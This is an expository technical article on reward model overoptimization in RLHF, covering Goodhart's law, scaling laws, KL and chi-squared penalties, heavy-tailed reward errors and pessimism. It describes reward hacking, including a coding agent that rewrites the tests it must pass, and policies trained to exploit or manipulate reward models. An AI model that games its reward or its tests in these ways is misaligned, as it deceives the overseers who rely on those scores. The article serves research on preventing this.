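# Methods for mitigating overoptimization of learned reward models

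## What reward model overoptimization is and how it is measured

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. People can't judge every response the model produces in training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The responses improve at first, but past a certain point the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about stalls and then drops, because high scores increasingly result from the reward model's mistakes.

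The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With reward models, the measure is a neural network, so researchers can change its size and training data and plot the results.

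### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They started from a language model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. A fixed starting model of this kind is called the reference policy. The copy that training changes is called the policy, and mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Hired labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, producing a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

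Choices between pairs are not yet scores. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y) and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two such numbers:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is a language model with a new output layer that yields this single number in place of a next word. For every pair in the data, training lowers the loss

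−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is the logistic function in the line above. If the chosen response leads by two points the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by two points the loss is about 2.13, so the training effort goes mostly into pairs that the model still gets wrong. Since only differences enter, the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers often shift the scores so that some baseline, such as the reference policy's average, sits at zero.

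Most experiments use the finished reward model in one of two ways. The first is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and PPO changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, while limiting how far each update moves the policy from a recent version. The second is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Although best-of-n is simple, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement learning model in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web.

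### How far the policy has moved

To plot quality against "amount of optimization" one needs a unit for the latter, and the field settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], over responses y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. OpenAI describes a special case in which one samples from the reference policy until a response falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of that subset's probability, so 10 nats corresponds to a subset that the reference policy produces about once in 22,000 samples.

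For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy can be derived from how responses rank. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n samples it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over best-of-n responses. Since log u averages −1/n over those responses, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. Because the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence, even a large computing budget can't move best-of-n far from the reference policy.

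The derivation assumes that no response comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the value given by the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact for long responses that are each very improbable, as long as n is not too large, but it can greatly overstate the divergence for answers of a word or two.

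### Overoptimization, overfitting and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the learned score that training raises, and the gold reward is the score that serves as ground truth in an experiment. Overoptimization occurs when further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, which is a failure on held-out data from the same distribution. An overfitted reward model has memorized its training pairs and does worse on fresh pairs of the same kind, so a developer can detect the problem by setting some comparisons aside. A reward model that passes this test can still be overoptimized, because the test uses responses from the old policy and the trained policy no longer produces responses like those. This gap is called distribution shift. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, describes overoptimization as a measurement problem and not a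 generalization problem. This is right about the policy, which does reach higher scores, even on new prompts, but it understates the reward model's role. A reward model that gives a high score to an unfamiliar type of bad response has failed to generalize, and a same-distribution test set can't reveal this failure.

Reward hacking is a wider term than overoptimization. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply it to any case in which a model raises a proxy while bypassing or degrading the intended objective. Their proxies include AI judges, unit tests, and the logs and tools of software agents. A coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass, for example, is reward hacking without a learned reward model. Overoptimization, as researchers measure it, concerns a learned preference score and appears as a curve that rises, peaks and then declines.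 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that the same inverted U appears in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, so the score need not sit in a separate network.

### Measuring the decline

The most direct way to measure overoptimization is to have people judge the policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the penalty for diverging from the reference policy so that some policies stayed close to it and others moved very far away. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policy's summaries increasingly less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with their preferences.

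Their tests of the reward models suggest where such a gap comes from. They had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A bias toward length like this slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, but optimization can exploit it to raise the score by making summaries longer without making them better.

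Human comparisons are expensive, though, and a study like this one yields only a few noisy data points. Lambert describes a cheaper check used by Anthropic researchers. They split the preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimized a policy against one model, and scored it with both. The growing gap between the two scores indicates how far the policy has exploited quirks of the model it trained against. The check cannot detect errors that both halves of the data share.

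Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people entirely with a model. Their gold reward was the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following system of that year. The models they used are from the GPT-3 generation, but most later experiments on the subject copy their design. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy produced pairs of responses to instructions, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair was labeled as preferred, with no noise added. They held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n and recorded the gold score throughout. In nearly all PPO runs, they set the explicit KL penalty to zero because they had found that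 it did not improve the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence.

One pool of N responses is enough to measure best-of-n for every n up to N. If the responses are ranked from worst to best by proxy reward, the response with rank i has the highest proxy reward in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets of size n. Weighting each response's gold reward by its share of subsets and adding the results gives the expected gold reward for that n.

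One prompt in the experiment was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the selected answer was a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but gold scores averaged over many prompts form smooth curves.

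### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that the curves become simple when one plots them against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the reference policy's gold reward set to zero, they fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the initial gain and β the later damage, with separate values for each method. Both forms are empirical. The researchers tried several and kept what fitted, and they say themselves that the reinforcement learning form probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n form did pass a real test. They chose it with data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats; the new points fell where the formula had put them.

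For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero gives α − 2βd = 0, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or roughly n = 1,400. At d = 5, or 25 nats, the gain is back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1. Substituting this into the law gives a peak height of β·d, or β·exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again invented values, d is e^1.5, or about 4.48, and the peak comes at about 20 nats with a gold reward of about 1.79. The peak is sensitive to small changes in α and β because their ratio is in an exponent. Raising β to 0.5 moves the peak to about 7.4 nats and lowers its height to 1.36.

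That sensitivity is why the size of the reward model matters so much. In the best-of-n fits, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning fits, a single α worked for all sizes, and β shrank as the reward model grew. Larger reward models gave higher peaks at larger divergences.

More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Larger models did not pass this threshold substantially earlier. New comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss to 0.684, while 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The researchers found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data,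 a gap that Aouad and colleagues addressed in 2026 with a law for the number of comparisons.

The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

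The fits also show that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, so a cap on KL divergence chosen for one method does not suit the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-n summaries similarly at equal average proxy reward, even though the PPO policy was further from its starting point.

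### Why the gold reward falls

A formula with a β term describes the decline but does not explain it. For explanations, researchers mostly turn to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four mechanisms.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects the errors that most inflate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest are not proportionally more skilled. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes into a region where the earlier relation between measure and goal no longer holds. If longer answers were always better among the short and medium ones a reward model was trained on, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Causal Goodhart occurs when measure and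 goal are correlated only because of some other factor. If informative answers happen to be long, making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with goals of its own, that deliberately manipulates the measure.

The regressional case has an exact formula. Let the proxy reward be the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then

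E[X | proxy = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With means of zero and equal variances, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, so half of the apparent gain is noise. But the fraction at the end of the formula is always positive, so expected gold reward still rises with proxy reward. This kind of noise therefore flattens the curve but can't bend it down. Since the measured curves do bend down, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or another mechanism is at work. They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional effects and the β term mainly to extremal effects, which involve responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This explanation is plausible and consistent with β shrinking for larger reward models, but none of their runs isolates the two effects.

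*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It distinguishes a weak law, where further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong law, where it does harm. Long-tailed discrepancies make harm more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a similar classification without assuming that error and goal are independent. The view that regressional Goodhart is harmless therefore applies to well-behaved errors, such as normally distributed ones, and whether a reward model's errors are well behaved has to be tested empirically.

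### What a synthetic gold model can show about people

A gold model provides a ground truth that researchers can query as often as they like, which made it possible to measure precise curves. This setup supports conclusions only about how a learned reward model's score diverges from that of the gold model that labeled its training data as a policy optimizes against it, and how this divergence changes with the reward model's size and data. In human comparisons of Reddit summaries, quality also rose and then fell, so the basic shape is not an artifact of synthetic labels.

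This design does not measure the gap between labels and what people actually want. Labelers sometimes choose responses that only look right, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main source of overoptimization that their design leaves out. The gold model is also an imperfect judge. In the riddle above, it gave 0.55 to the best of 30,000 responses, a sentence about potholes, and only 0.48 to the sponge answer.

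The fitted values transfer even less well than the shape of the curve. Gold and proxy models in the 2022 experiments shared an architecture, and reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a flaw common to both would not lower the gold score. The synthetic labels were also noiseless, whereas people disagree with one another. Aouad and colleagues later tested noisy labels, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, and their fits became slightly looser but kept the same form. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

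The scaling laws also leave out adversarial effects, because the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models could do so, and Wang and colleagues now treat manipulation of the evaluator as a separate category of reward hacking. So the KL divergence, in nats, at which a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's quality peaked is a poor guide to where a current model's quality would start to fall.

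## What a KL penalty does and when it fails

The usual guard against overoptimization is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Instead of the proxy reward r alone, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the policy's own responses and β is the price of one nat, in points of reward. Reward models learn mostly from responses similar to the reference policy's, so their scores should be most reliable near it.

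### The policy that the penalty selects

This objective has an exact solution. KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit under one average:

E[r − β · log(π/π_ref)] = −β · E[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))]

Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all responses. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

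and the objective becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use this relation to track how far a training run still is from its optimum.

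Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point. Under π*, the higher-scoring response is about 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. These ratios are the same whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake by the reward model.

The policy π* also has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, because any policy with the same divergence and a higher proxy reward would score higher on the objective. Whether gold reward rises with proxy reward depends on the reward model's errors.

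### Three ways to limit movement

With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses β, and how far the policy moves depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. With an adaptive penalty, the developer chooses a target KL divergence, and the training program raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as common practice.

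Unlike a KL penalty, which measures change from the starting policy, PPO's limit on each update measures change from a recent version of the policy. That version is updated during training, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large change. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without an explicit penalty. PPO's limit still slowed that growth considerably. It also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

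In practice, the reward model usually scores the finished response, while the penalty is applied to each token as β times the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on training without labels, describes a weakness of such tokenwise penalties. When a model earns reward for final answers that agree with the majority of its own attempts, it can make those answers uniform by changing only a few tokens, which incurs a far smaller penalty than changing the reasoning before them. Gao and colleagues had already made the more general point that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

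### What the penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. The weight did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. A larger penalty only made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training early.

At a given divergence, a larger penalty raised the proxy reward, as expected from the formula for π*, but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The researchers warn that they saw signs that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and the comparison covers only one pair of model sizes. If the result holds more generally, a KL penalty only limits how far a policy diverges. It can keep the policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but setting β to do this requires knowing where the peak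 is.

### When a small divergence does not mean a small error

Kwa and colleagues showed that a policy can do a lot of damage while staying close to the reference policy, so a KL penalty may not prevent overoptimization. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error, and ask what limiting KL divergence guarantees about V.

The answer depends on how fast extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

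e^(sx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

which means that the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Distributions whose tails shrink like a power of x are heavy-tailed.

Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, another distribution can reach any chosen mean while keeping its KL divergence from the original below any positive limit. The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, scaling up everything above the threshold evenly and scaling down the rest. The mean rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of responses now scores above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(X > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the increase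 in the mean remains.

For example, suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The mean reward is then 2, and one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now raise that share to one in 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats

One response in 1,000 now scores above 10,000. In this distribution, those responses average 20,000, so the mean rises by about 20. The other 999 are as good or bad as before. Doing the same with a threshold of one million adds about 2,000 to the mean, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats.

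When the reward is normally distributed, reweighting the distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by s · √(2 · KL), where s is the standard deviation. No other policy raises the mean more at the same KL divergence. The 0.0105 nats that produced a 20-point gain above would raise the mean by only about 0.15 standard deviations here.

Another theorem extends the result to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, with no outside randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore produce any reweighting of complete responses, including the one just constructed.

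True value need not rise along with the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence limits how much its mean can grow, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed, some policies arbitrarily close to the reference policy have arbitrarily high proxy reward but hardly any more true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and proving it requires no assumption about how errors and true value are related.

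The positive result assumes that V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and that V has no upper limit. Under these conditions, lowering β toward zero makes the average true value under the optimal policy grow without limit. This follows from the formula for π*, where exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor reweights the errors without changing the distribution of V, which is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reward model and the same β. The only harm from the errors is that some of the KL divergence goes to reweighting them, which doesn't raise the true value.

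These theorems are far from describing a real training run. Responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and their rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, although they may look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. The theorems also prove that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, and true value might rise too. They worry more about a cap on KL divergence or an adaptive β. Once the divergence can't grow, a policy can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may offset the divergence they add by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall. They base this argument on a toy model and did not test it.

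The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. They analyzed a procedure that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent and their tail is heavy enough compared with that of V, the average true value of the remaining responses falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises. This happens because an enormous score is more likely to come from one extreme error than from a good response with a moderate error.

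### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on generated text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

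Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for ordinary text, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved normally, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy and would gain only 0.026 points of reward. Keeping only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary responses would produce the same divergence and gain far more reward.

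These results suggest light tails, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score does not strictly prove a light-tailed error. The reward models also date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of current models, writing in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on.

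To test the effect of heavy tails, they created them artificially. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and a larger one supplied the gold reward. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at the eighth power a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, but it rose and leveled off when they replaced KL with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10. These divergences penalize large probability ratios more than KL does, and at order 2 they are closely related to the chi-squared divergence.

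The collapse under KL is expected from the theorems. The comparison between penalties is less clear because the researchers gave them all a weight of 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so its penalty was also stronger, which may explain some of the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token patterns, this time without altering the scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores still became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's ratings of the same outputs rose and then fell. So a reward model's scores may look light-tailed on ordinary text but become heavier-tailed once a policy is trained to exploit the model's weaknesses.

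### Light tails with errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues measured a clear decline in gold reward during optimization, even though the positive theorem seems to predict good results if reward models are mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true value, though they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

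They give a small example with no heavy tails and no average bias. True value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the reward model adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2, and otherwise it makes no error. To score above 6, a response must either have a true value above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws, or be a mediocre response with a large positive error, which happens about once in a thousand. Nearly all of the top scorers are therefore mediocre, and raising the score threshold further doesn't help.

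Errors in real reward models are likely to depend on the response in a similar way. For example, the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues found favors a whole class of summaries that a policy can easily learn to write. This dependence cannot be detected from the shape of the score distribution, so a test for heavy tails can reveal heavy-tailed errors but cannot rule out errors that depend on the response.

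### How programs compute the penalty

All of this assumes that training really applies the penalty in the formula. No program can sum over every possible response, so it estimates KL divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to generate. Let L be the log of the policy's probability for a token divided by the reference policy's. Three estimators are common:

- K1 = L
- K2 = L²/2
- K3 = L + exp(−L) − 1

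K1 and K3 both equal the KL divergence on average. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative for a single token, and it usually varies less. If the policy gives a token probability 0.1 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31.

An estimator with the right average can still push the weights in the wrong direction. An implementation can either subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Differentiating it treats the sampled tokens as fixed and ignores that changing the weights also changes which tokens the policy will produce. Tang and Munos analyzed how this affects each estimator. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, penalizes the reversed divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), so training moves toward a different optimum from π*. K2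 has the wrong average but the right gradient, at least for a single token.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four of these combinations by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
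| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | reversed divergence, token by token | stable, lower scores |

With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the margins were 16% and 4%. This ranking may not hold for every kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that in diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right, K3 caused sudden gradient spikes and only K2 trained stably.

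The choice of estimator matters more when the policy is far from its reference. Tang and Munos found little difference between K3 in the loss and a correct gradient when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference policy. When they used the penalty to pull an 8-billion-parameter model toward a distant 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 reduced it little. Overoptimization is mainly a problem when the policy is far from its reference, so a faulty estimator is likely to fail when the penalty is most needed.

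Large training runs often use responses generated by a slightly older version of the policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that all three estimators then give biased gradients unless the program corrects for the difference between the older and current versions.

### Training without the penalty

Some recent work weakens the penalty or drops it. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes applying it mainly where the original model was confident, so that the policy can explore elsewhere, and reports better results than the standard penalty on addition problems. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave higher scores when the policy learned from its own fresh responses. When it learned from older responses, training was unstable without a penalty, but even a weight of 0.005 was enough to stabilize it.

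Shah and colleagues computed rewards by checking answers, so their runs had no learned reward model to exploit. A policy could move far from its reference with little harm as long as it still answered correctly. With a learned reward model, the same movement shifts the policy's outputs away from the data the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues used no explicit KL penalty in nearly all their runs, but they could use a gold model to tell when to stop.

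## Coverage, pessimism and stronger divergences

A small KL divergence does not rule out large reward errors, so a better penalty would track a quantity that limits those errors. One candidate, from offline reinforcement learning (the study of learning from a fixed dataset), is how well the data cover the responses a policy produces.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with the coverage coefficient

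C(π) = the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over responses y drawn from π

If the responses in the preference data came from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient C is 1 for the reference policy itself, and higher values mean worse coverage. For a policy that always gives the same response, C is one over that response's probability under the reference policy, which is enormous for a paragraph of text. For best-of-n, the density n·u^(n−1) from the KL calculation gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or about 32 for best-of-64.

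A large KL divergence always means poor coverage, because the coverage coefficient C is at least exp(KL), which is about 22,000 at 10 nats. Coverage can also be poor when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier heavy-tail example, the policy has a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats but a C of about 101.

Theorists use the coefficient to say how much data a method needs to do nearly as well as some good policy π. If a method simply maximizes the estimated reward, the amount generally depends on the worst-covered candidate, because badly overestimating one candidate's reward can be enough to make the method choose it. The requirement that the data cover every candidate is called all-policy concentrability. Language models can produce almost any text, so no realistic dataset meets it. Single-policy concentrability is much less demanding, because the amount of data depends only on C(π) for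 the policy one wants to match. The data can then be useless for judging most other policies, as long as the method avoids choosing them by mistake.

### Pessimism

Pessimism is the standard way to avoid such mistakes. It means valuing each option at a low estimate that is still consistent with the data.

A bandit problem, in which one picks an action and receives a reward with no further steps, shows why this helps. Suppose a developer has to choose one stock reply for a help page. Reply A satisfied 600 of 1,000 test users. The developer also tried 100 other replies on four users each, and each of these has a true satisfaction rate of 40%. The chance that such a reply satisfies all four of its testers is 2.6%, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 93%. A developer who chooses the reply with the highest average will therefore usually choose a lucky one that is worse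 than A.

A pessimistic developer subtracts a margin of error from each reply's score before comparing them, say 1/√m for a reply tested on m users. Reply A then scores 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57, while a reply with a perfect record from four users scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the developer chooses A. Adding more replies tested on only four users makes perfect records by chance more common, but it can't change the choice because none of those replies can score above 0.5.

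Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied pessimism to preference data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(x, y) of known features φ, which could come from a language model without its last layer. Ordinary reward model training uses maximum likelihood, so it picks the weights θ̂ that make the recorded preferences most probable. Their pessimistic method considers all weights within a statistical margin of θ̂ and values each policy at the lowest average reward that any of them gives. For a policy with average features φ̄, that value is

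θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − margin · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

The matrix Σ summarizes the feature differences between the responses that labelers compared, and the small constant λ keeps the inverse finite. The deduction is large when the policy's features point in a direction in which the compared responses rarely differed. The vector v holds the features of a typical response. It is subtracted because comparisons reveal only differences, so a feature that all responses share should not count as uncertain.

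Zhu and colleagues proved that there is a four-action bandit where maximizing the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. On the same problem, the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons. The maximum-likelihood estimate is accurate in the directions that the data cover, and the failure comes from maximizing it over actions that the data don't cover.

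Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used directly with a neural reward model. They suggest that the usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy serves the same purpose, and say that their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for it. Huang and colleagues disagree, arguing that a KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism but that the chi-squared divergence is strong enough.

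### Why the chi-squared divergence tracks reward error

Let e be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε² be the average of e² under the reference policy. The average size of the error under another policy π satisfies

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] · E_ref[e²]) = √C(π) · ε

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because averaging the squared ratio under the reference policy is the same as averaging the ratio under π. If the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1, the average error under π is at most 0.2 when C = 4 and at most 1 when C = 100. Preference data contain information only about differences in reward, so Huang and colleagues apply this argument to errors in those differences.

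They define the chi-squared divergence as

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]

Expanding the square gives χ² = ½(C − 2 + 1), so C = 1 + 2χ². (Some authors omit the ½, which gives C = 1 + χ².) A chi-squared penalty is therefore a penalty on poor coverage. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which Zhang and colleagues tested as a replacement for KL, is the logarithm of C.

With weight β, the penalty is βC/2, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. The possible overestimate grows only with √C, so the penalty eventually exceeds it as C grows. The difference ε√C − βC/2 is at most ε²/(2β) for any policy. A KL penalty gives no such bound, because C can be huge even when the KL divergence is tiny.

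The argument holds only if ε², the average squared error, is finite. If the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than 1/t², ε² is infinite, and the construction that defeats a KL penalty also defeats a chi-squared penalty.

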